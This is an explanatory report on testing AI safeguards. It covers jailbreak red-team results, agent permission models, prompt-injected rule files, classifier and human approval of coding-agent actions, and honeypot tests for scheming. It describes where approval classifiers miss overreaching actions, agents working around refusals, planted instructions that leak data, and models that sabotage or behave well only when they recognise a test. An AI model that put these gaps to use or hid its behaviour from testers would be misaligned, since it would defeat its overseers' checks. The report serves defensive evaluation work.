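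Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds, so that experts settle their disagreements before the test instead of when they read the results. A similar threshold for safeguards might be that no red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak in under 100 hours. This would be easier to check than a limit on expected damage, but the developer would still have to explain why 100 hours is enough.

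### When one jailbreak serves everyone

An evasion curve describes attackers who each have to defeat the safeguards themselves. If one of them posts a universal jailbreak online, the others can copy it, and their evasion time falls to almost zero. In the fraud example, the added damage would then rise towards $1.18 million a year. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks reflects this problem, since each rating depends partly on how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak.

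Clymer and colleagues respond that a jailbreak takes time to cause damage. Someone who starts a fraud scheme on the day the jailbreak appears still needs weeks of work, and someone already halfway through only works faster from then on. They simulated a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly fail completely. With their illustrative inputs, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month would act in time.

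The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when they start. That may be wrong for a jailbreak that spreads on social media, and extra attempts would shorten the three months. Clymer and colleagues also accept that the argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, because the developer would have no time to react, and they leave that problem open.

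### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic made a less formal argument of this kind for a real model, Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, so it added stricter safeguards as a precaution. These included filters, a bounty programme and paid monitoring of black markets.

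Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers were less detailed on average than those of an unprotected model, although this was probably in large part because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

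The 50-hour average covers only the four who finished, so it is a poor guide to how long the other 335 would have needed. The fastest time matters more for a jailbreak that people can share. That time was 33 hours, less than a working week, while Anthropic expected a weapons project to take weeks or months. Even if a novice needed several times as long, the delay alone might not deter someone committed to such a project. The argument therefore depends heavily on finding and repairing jailbreaks.

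The test conditions also differed from real use. The red team attacked older filters with questions about chemical weapons, whereas the filters on Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. The newer filters were also smaller and designed to block fewer legitimate requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust. They blocked 98.3% of a fixed set of earlier successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for a previous version, but this test did not measure resistance to new attacks.

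Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It did not calculate an expected level of damage because it lacked solid real-world statistics. It could retrain a filter in under an hour and test it in another hour or two, though deployment might take days. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its argument, it would take corrective action within 30 days. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an article in the newsletter ailabwatch, called the published evidence decent but "not a full valid safety case".

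By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for these safeguards, consistent with its prediction. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that its bounty programme and outside red-teamers found privately. It rated the risk as "very low but not negligible". Its August report changed that rating to "low", according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

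The August report also revealed a failure that could not have been found by measuring how long red teams take to get past the filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. For them, the filters added nothing to the time needed to get harmful help. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the claim that safeguards stay in place rests on the developer's own policies and on outsiders being unlikely to remove them. No outsider removed Anthropic's filters, but they were still off on these platforms for 11 months.

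## Permission models and how their limits are tested

Unlike a filter, a permission model can stop a harmful request without recognising it, because the operator sets its limits in advance. For example, if a shop's refund agent has no permission to export the customer list, it can't do so even if it receives a convincing email requesting the list.

### Five ways to grant a permission

The simplest model grants permissions by role. A shop, for example, might create a role called "support agent" that may look up orders, read courier updates, send replies and issue refunds. Every program with that role gets all four permissions. An auditor can read the whole policy in a minute. But an agent can still issue refunds while answering a question about opening hours, because the role doesn't change with the task.

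Attribute-based permissions depend on the details of each request. The refund service might pay only if the order belongs to the customer, the parcel arrived in the last 60 days and the order's refunds total no more than $100. These rules are more precise but depend on accurate details. If the service takes the customer's identity from the model's output instead of the order record, a fraudster can get past the rule by misleading the model.

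A capability is a permission that a program holds and presents, usually as a digital token. When the email about the broken lamp arrives, the harness could obtain a token for one refund of up to $64, on that order, in the next ten minutes. The main danger is theft, because anyone with a copy of an ordinary token can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes long-lived tokens and keys that people leave unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends short-lived, narrow-purpose tokens and points to a protocol that also requires a token's holder to prove possession of a secret key. In September, NIST (2026) completed separate guidance on protecting tokens from misuse.

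An agent can act with authority that a user delegates to it. Suppose a shop supervisor who may approve refunds of up to $400 asks the agent to pay one of $150. The shop has to decide whether the agent may use her limit, and whether that permission covers later refunds. If she gives the agent her password, it can do everything she can, and the log will record the refund as hers. NIST advises giving each agent its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. This is harder when the agent belongs to a customer, because the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

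A sandbox limits what a program can reach on a computer or network. The shop could run its agent in a container with access to only one folder, the order system, the refund service and the mail server. These limits apply to any code the agent runs, including code nobody anticipated. But a sandbox can't block a $640 refund while allowing a $64 one, because both use the same permitted connection, so the shop would combine it with at least one of the other permission models.

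### Least privilege

All five models can follow the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task requires. The principle dates from the 1970s, but it is harder to apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper NIST published in February, asks how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take.

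Suppose an engineer lets the refund agent export the customer list for a one-off report and forgets to withdraw the permission. A tester who tries forbidden actions will find nothing wrong, because exporting the list isn't forbidden. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the agent's permissions with what its work requires. If the agent passes tasks to other agents, correct and well-enforced permissions for the first agent don't limit what the others do on its behalf. The shop therefore needs to test enforcement, the policy itself and delegation separately.

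### Trying forbidden actions

To test enforcement, the tester uses the agent's credential to attempt actions the agent is not permitted to do. Token tests include presenting an expired token, a token for another order and a token the agent has already used. Sandbox tests include trying to open a file outside the permitted folder and trying to connect to an unlisted address.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examines 157 open-source agent projects and describes how the developers of browser-use, an agent that operates a web browser, probe its limits. They test whether adding login text to a web address gets the agent past its domain checks, and whether it can reach private addresses on the local network.

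An agent can often take the same action by more than one route. The refund agent might be able to pay a customer through the refund service, by running an old script or by writing directly to the payments database. A limit on the service doesn't affect the script. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes to similar powers in 152 of the 157 projects, often with uneven protection. They recommend defining each control by the action or asset it protects, so that it applies on every route, and writing tests that fail if somebody removes the control.

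Five actions, three routes and four token states make 60 combinations, few enough for the shop to try them all after every release. One attempt at each is usually good evidence, since these checks are conventional software.

The tester should also look for leftover credentials that the agent can reach. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find such credentials and use them to gain more access. Testing only the agent's official permissions would miss this.

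### Removing one permission at a time

In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a way to find unnecessary permissions by experiment. They tested it on coding agents, which read a software project's rule files to learn how to build and test the program. An attacker can add instructions to these files that are unrelated to the work.

In their example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, and a rule file also tells it to upload an archive to an outside server. Aletheia works in four steps:

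1. A language model translates the rule file into separate permissions. The upload needs three: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the server.
2. Aletheia builds one sandbox with all the permissions, and then one for each permission in which only that permission is missing.
3. The agent does the same task in every sandbox, starting from the same files. For *n* permissions this takes *n* + 1 runs, or four in the example.
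4. The same tests check the renamed function after each run.

The rule file stays the same throughout, so the agent still receives the instruction to upload the archive even when the sandbox blocks it. Let *C* be the full set-up, *C*₋ₚ the set-up without permission *p*, and *A* the set of actions that a set-up allows. Aletheia calls *p* unnecessary if:

the task passes under *C*, the task passes under *C*₋ₚ, and *A*(*C*₋ₚ) ⊊ *A*(*C*)

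The last condition is that removing the permission must take away some access. If another permission lets the agent read the whole folder containing the archive, the agent can still read the archive after its specific permission is removed, so a successful run doesn't show whether it needed the archive.

Aletheia flagged all 314 rule files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.5% (Wilson interval 1.2% to 9.9%). Testing a harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22.

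The simplicity of the test helps explain the perfect detection rate. Every file faced the same task, renaming one function, which requires very little access. An attack that misuses a permission the task needs would be much harder to detect. For example, the refund agent has to email customers, so the lamp task fails without that permission. Aletheia would therefore not flag the permission, even if a planted instruction caused the agent to leak customers' addresses by email.

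An agent may pass a single task without a permission that it needs for the rest of its job. The refund agent can deal with the broken lamp without courier updates, but it needs them when a customer reports a missing parcel. The shop also may not be able to remove several permissions together, even if the agent passes without each one. If the agent can find an order by its number or by the customer's email address, it can lose either lookup but not both. The result also depends on the tests. If they don't check whether the customer received a reply, the permission to send replies will look unnecessary.

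An agent can fail a run even if it doesn't need the missing permission. As Shi and colleagues point out, it may have chosen a bad plan or run out of its allotted steps. Suppose the refund agent completes the lamp task 90% of the time, with or without the permission to export the customer list. In 19% of cases, at least one of the two runs will fail and Aletheia won't flag the permission.

The shop could repeat the runs with 20 tasks that cover its usual cases. With six permissions, each repetition would take 20 × 7 = 140 runs. A permission that none of the 20 tasks needs is a strong candidate for removal, although someone should first check whether a rare task, such as a product recall, needs it.

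### New permissions for each task

Even a carefully pruned permission list gives an agent every permission that any of its tasks requires. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes issuing permissions task by task instead. The agent's role determines which permissions it can receive. A classifier separate from the agent reads the task description and predicts which of those permissions the task needs. A fixed rule then removes forbidden combinations, such as being able to both read a database and send email outside the company.

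The fixed rule targets what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into leaking data. The refund agent needs all three because it looks up order records, reads strangers' emails and sends replies. Banning the combination would shut the agent down, so the shop would need a narrower rule, such as allowing replies only to the address on the order. Noyan acknowledges a similar problem with bans that treat internal and external destinations alike.

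The classifier would also be easier to mislead at the shop, because it reads emails that a fraudster could write, whereas employees write the tasks in Noyan's design. Even if misled, the classifier could grant no more than the role's maximum permissions, excluding forbidden combinations. The shop can test this limit by replacing the classifier with a program that approves everything.

Noyan checked the data intended for training the classifier but has not yet tested the complete system. A language model wrote 600 tasks for a fictional company and, in a separate step, chose the permissions each task needed from a list of 15. One reviewer labelled 60 of these tasks without seeing the model's choices, then reconsidered every disagreement after reading the model's reasons.

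| Measure of the model's choices | Against the reviewer's first labels | After the reviewer reconsidered |
|---|---|---|
| Over-granting rate | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Under-granting rate | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Tasks with exactly the right permissions | 68.3% | 85.0% |

The last row may matter most to a shop, since one missing permission can stop a refund. With 60 tasks, the Wilson interval for the 85% runs from 74% to 92%. The second column may be too favourable, because the reviewer was judging their own earlier answers. In the 20 disagreements, the reviewer sided with the model in 10, kept their own answer in 8 and left 2 undecided. None of these figures measures how a trained classifier would perform in a real company.

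The exercise also tested the role limits. At first, the tasks included 46 cases in which a department needed a permission outside its maximum. Engineers, for example, received email from outside the company, but their role did not allow the agent to read it. After Noyan revised the policy, three cases remained. Some revisions widened the limits, so the drop shows that the roles fit the work better, not that they became stricter.

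A company that doesn't yet trust its new policy can run the system in observe-only mode. The agent keeps all its role's permissions, and the system records each time it uses a permission that the new policy would have withheld. At a shop, for example, a month of these records would show which legitimate refunds the policy would block. These might include refunds that a classifier couldn't foresee from the first email alone, such as when a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent discovers that the courier lost it.

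### When agents delegate to agents

Suppose the refund agent passes the lamp complaint to a second agent, which handles warranty claims and may pay up to $500. If the refund service checks only the second agent's credential, a customer who misleads the first agent can get $500. Security engineers call the second agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

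The usual remedy is attenuation, which means authority can shrink but not grow as agents pass it on. If *P*₁ is the set of permissions the first agent has for a task, and *P*₂ and *P*₃ are those of the next two agents, then *P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁. The Decentralized Identity Foundation lists the ability to share only part of one's permissions as a requirement for delegation. NIST points to the Transaction Tokens specification, which is meant to carry the original authority along a chain of people and agents.

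To test attenuation, the tester asks the first agent for something that only the second may do, such as a $300 refund, and checks that no money moved. The request should also fail after two or three handovers. The tester can also withdraw the first agent's authority while the second is still working, and check that the log records the original request and every agent involved.

Attenuation doesn't cap the total if agents can copy their authority. An agent with a $100 limit might give three helpers a $100 limit each. No helper has more authority than the first agent, but together they could refund $300 on one order unless the refund service keeps a running total.

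NIST's work on these problems is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle authority that an agent uses "on behalf of" somebody, and how to tie its actions to a person's authorisation. Their concept paper leaves both questions open and proposes a project to try out existing standards, including OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens. The initial project would exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, such as a customer's own shopping agent.

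*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST drew on the comments for its August post and published a second post in October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The NCCoE, the centre responsible for the project, has also released a summary of the comments. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI), still lists a draft project description as a future step.

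### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An agent can stay within its permissions at every step and still cause harm. For example, a refund agent might be allowed to read order notes, look up customers and send replies. A fraudster could place an order with a note that asks the agent to include another customer's address in its next reply. If the agent complies, it discloses the address through routine actions that its role, sandbox and refund limit all allow.

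Dai and colleagues call such sequences risk chains. In 149 of the 157 projects, they found a possible path from a stored password or key, through an action chosen by the model, to places such as logs or other programs. In 45 projects, they found a path from untrusted text to a later action. They present these paths as candidates for review, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

No tester can try every sequence of tool calls. Five tools allow 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences of six calls, even before counting the values each call could contain. Starting from the outcome the shop wants to prevent is more practical. The tester could add a fictional customer with a unique address to the records, then send the agent many kinds of hostile emails and order notes. If the address appears in a reply to anyone else, the agent fails the test, whatever steps it took.

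A rule can also take earlier steps into account. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's inputs came from and using that to decide what it may do next. The shop could then hold any reply that contains data from another customer's order. This rule would stop the leaked address, but not a sequence of actions that harms customers in a way the shop hadn't considered.

### What developers test

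Open-source developers often limit what their agents can do, but they rarely test those limits by attacking the model. Dai and colleagues counted the kinds of tests they could find in 157 popular open-source projects as they stood in May 2026.

| Tests found in the project | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 | 60.5% |
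| Evaluations, benchmarks or attack exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests with planted instructions or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

The counts show which tests exist but not how good they are, and a project may have private tests that the researchers couldn't see. The researchers also didn't measure how consistently different reviewers applied the labels. Even so, 97.8% of the projects where attacks through untrusted text were a concern had no test for them (last row). A test may show that an agent's list of blocked websites works, but not what the agent will do when a permitted website contains instructions to send a file somewhere.

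Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, 103 had a sandbox or similar isolation, and 98 had explicit permission rules. In the 45 without visible isolation, a command that a person approved by mistake could run with all of that person's access.

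## Approval of actions by people and by classifiers

Approval is a control that holds an action until a person or a program agrees to it. At the shop, the refund service holds any request that would take an order's refunds above $100 until a supervisor approves it. This lets the shop refund a $140 lamp that arrived broken, which a fixed limit would prevent. But the supervisor can approve a refund by mistake, so a tester has to measure how often that happens.

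Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may propose hundreds of commands in a session. Either a person or a classifier, usually a second language model, can decide whether to approve each command.

### From referral to refusal

An approval system first needs rules for which actions to refer for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which deny rules block some actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and a person decides the rest. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. The shop might allow order lookups, ban exports of the customer list and refer the $140 refund.

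Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces the person for most approval decisions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, reading files and editing them inside the project folder mostly need no review, and the classifier checks most other actions. OpenAI's Codex sends actions that would leave its sandbox to a model reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. A tester who examines only the reviewer will miss any harm caused by the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox.

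The quality of an approval also depends on what the approver can see. A person often sees only the next command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that this stops the agent from arguing for approval and keeps hostile web pages away from the classifier. But it also means the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the Codex reviewer does see tool results.

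An approval should cover only the exact action the approver reviewed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends a fresh check if the details change after approval. The shop's tester could get approval for a $140 refund, change the amount to $410 and see whether the service pays the new amount.

After a refusal, both coding products give the agent the reason and tell it to find a safer approach rather than work around the refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. Here too the tester should let the run continue after a refusal, since an agent that is refused a $140 payment might send a $140 voucher instead.

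Repeated refusals eventually interrupt the run. Claude Code pauses and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex stops its current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits matter because each new attempt is another chance for a dangerous action to get through. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three versions of a dangerous action gets through.

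Unattended runs need their own test because nobody is available to approve actions. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

### One dangerous command per tester

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Measuring how often users approve dangerous commands requires planting some among the prompts they review.

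Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode blocked. Its published totals give this breakdown:

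| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Requiring both to approve would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little to the classifier.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many prompts, but fatigue can't explain why the testers' block rate was already so low near the start.

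The setting limits what the study can show about developers at work. The testers weren't using their own code, so a bad command would not have harmed them. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. All the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default. The 75-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it may be smaller among developers protecting their own data.

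Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison involves real work, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier tasks.

People did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked an average of 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model allowed eight necessary actions and referred the other ten to the person,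 including all seven overreaching ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so they allowed almost half of the ones the model had correctly referred to them.

A third group set rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 81% of them and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. This group blocked less overreach than either of the other two, although the difference from the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

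Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. For example, 88% of participants who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The task hadn't requested the call, but they may have found it useful.

### Three test sets, three error rates

Anthropic's March post gives the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions. The classifier has a fast first stage that flags anything suspicious and a slower second stage that reasons about the flagged actions and clears many of them.

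| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached the user's request | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false blocks but roughly triples the misses. At a 0.4% false-block rate, an agent making only harmless tool calls would still reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls.

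The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic leaks is 4.4% to 7.3%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two sets contain different kinds of danger. Anthropic generated the leaks, which included sending secrets to outside addresses. Their danger is often visible in the command, and a user's request rarely seems to permit them. The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

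The 52 cases are more realistic, but they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The 11% miss rate in August came from a different set of commands and a later classifier, so it doesn't show that the 17% rate has improved.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provided better evidence of improvement by attacking the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

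In another outside test, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. This result provides less evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode.

OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. The two companies tested on different cases, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's classifier.

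### Stating what the agent may change

If classifiers misjudge consent, clearer permission should help. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Each agent did 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and an answer key listed what it was allowed to change. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted but didn't say whose, and the answer key listed only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and its checker approved.

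The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. Their checkers missed 54% of the 24 such actions in Claude Code, 93% of the 84 in Codex and 80% of the 35 in Qwen Code. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions.

In 132 of the 143 cases, the broken rule appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so the checker had no access to it. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, such as only Alex's files for one component in the development environment. The checkers judged the same recorded actions with and without that sentence. The first column below differs from the original results because the checkers judged the actions again.

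| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell together, which moving a classifier's threshold can't normally achieve. (The fall in Codex's false blocks could be chance.)

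Using stronger models did not solve the problem. Misses rose slightly in Codex and Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 in Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a missing answer as a block. False blocks on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the scope doesn't help if the checker ignores it. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them. If a supervisor limited refunds to Tuesday's late deliveries, a refund checker that approved a refund for a Wednesday delivery because it was only $20 would have the same fault.

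The clearer requests also changed the agents' behaviour. In 384 repeat runs of the tasks with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

These conditions are favourable because the added sentences came from the answer key and covered every rule, whereas a real user may forget one. The original requests were unusually hard because the benchmark's designers deliberately left them ambiguous. Readers can therefore learn little from a reported miss rate unless they also know what the requests permitted.

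### Showing what an action would do

Even a clear scope can't help an approver who doesn't know what a command does. "Delete the build files and rebuild" might run a project file that also deletes the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, address this with Caper, an October system that tries each command before approving it:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace and runs the command in a sandbox without network access.
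2. It records changed files, attempted connections, output and reads of protected files such as passwords.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

The researchers tested Caper on 682 coding tasks with a risk of harm, and on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of these 102 tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version was always an error.

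| Set-up | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Six existing systems | 14.8–21.2% | 35.3–94.1% | 0–15.7% (five systems) |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In the most informative comparison, the same approver model worked without the effects report. Harm occurred in 17.6% of the 102 tasks, and the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked the same share of safe twins. Observing the effects therefore helped mainly by letting the approver recognise harmless commands.

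One of the six systems was Claude Code's auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier and another company's model as the agent, so its results don't measure the product that Anthropic sells. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapted to Caper. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and behave well until later.

Caper can undo only changes inside its sandbox, so it couldn't try out a real refund. The shop's refund service could instead calculate the result without paying, and show that a $90 refund would bring the order's total to $180.

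Hossain and colleagues tested a similar idea on people in November. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests that broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user wanted an auditor to receive only invoice totals, but the agent had copied the raw invoices into the attachment. Volunteers who saw a plain prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the action's exact details approved 43.3%, and those who saw the user's instructions and a full log as well approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, with the combined effect stated explicitly, and approved 24.2%.

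More information also made people slower and slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. They approved 91.7% of these requests with the plain prompt and 85.8% in the fourth group. Spelling out the effect lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the interval runs from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise.

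### Which decisions to leave to people

The case for classifiers is strongest for frequent, routine decisions. Anthropic's August study is the most directly relevant because it compared people and a classifier on the same commands and measured the effect of long sessions. The alternative to a classifier is often no review, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

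Some decisions still belong to a person because the classifier has no authority to make them. It can only infer whether the shop would accept a $140 loss to keep a loyal customer, but the supervisor can decide to accept it. Yang and colleagues' results support asking about scope when a request doesn't specify it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March, it said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action.

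None of these studies tested whether such careful people outperform a classifier on rare, consequential decisions. Hossain and colleagues' best group blocked about 76% of unsafe requests, but half of the requests in that study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual commands. This suggests that people engage more with larger decisions, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. The case for human approval therefore rests more on authority and responsibility than on measured accuracy.

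A shop can use both human approval and a classifier. If an action is never legitimate, a deny rule is safer than asking a person to approve it, since Yan's participants often approved actions that the model had correctly referred to them. For unusual refunds, the classifier could refuse the clearly improper ones and send the rest to a supervisor. The supervisor would see the order's total refunds, the relevant policy and whether the shop could recover the money.

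The shop should then test the supervisor as well as the classifier, by planting improper requests among the real ones. Planting them too often would make the supervisor unusually alert, but planting one a week gives only 52 cases in a year. If the supervisor missed nine of them, the interval for the miss rate would again run from about 9% to 30%.

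## Tests that assume the model may act against its safeguards

A model may behave more carefully when it suspects it is being tested, much as a supervisor will probably read a refund request more closely if they suspect it is a test. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

Adding more test cases doesn't fix this. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a bad agent, one that would cover up its own mistaken refunds 5% of the time when it could. The shop gives the agent 200 opportunities in a test, and the agent takes none of them. If a bad agent behaved the same way in tests as at work, its chance of such a clean run would be 0.95^200, or about 0.004%, and the shop could almost rule one out. But suppose there is a 50% chance that a bad agent would recognise the whole test and behave well throughout. A bad agent would then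 pass about half the time, while a good one would always pass. After a clean run, the probability that the agent is bad is:

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) = 5.3%

The test has roughly halved the shop's doubt, but another 2,000 opportunities of the same kind would leave it at 5.3%. To learn more, the shop has to make the test harder for the agent to recognise, or ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on the agent behaving well.

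### Realistic opportunities to misbehave

A test of inclination checks whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini models coding tasks in software that the company's safety researchers use. They were looking for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's. In computer security, a honeypot is a system that lures attackers so that defenders can detect them, and in these tests the lure was a chance to tamper with a safeguard.

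*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests in which the task itself created an opportunity to misbehave, without any weaknesses planted in the software. A model that was simply doing the task had no reason to take that opportunity. The shop could similarly ask its agent to tidy the list of refunds awaiting review. An honest agent would have no reason to remove its own mistakes.

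The Gemini models did not scheme unprompted in a realistic internal setting. They sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. The models rarely showed that they suspected a test, and when they did, it was usually because of these prompts rather than the tasks. The sabotage is harder to interpret than the good behaviour because some of the models that attempted it may have been responding to what looked like a test.

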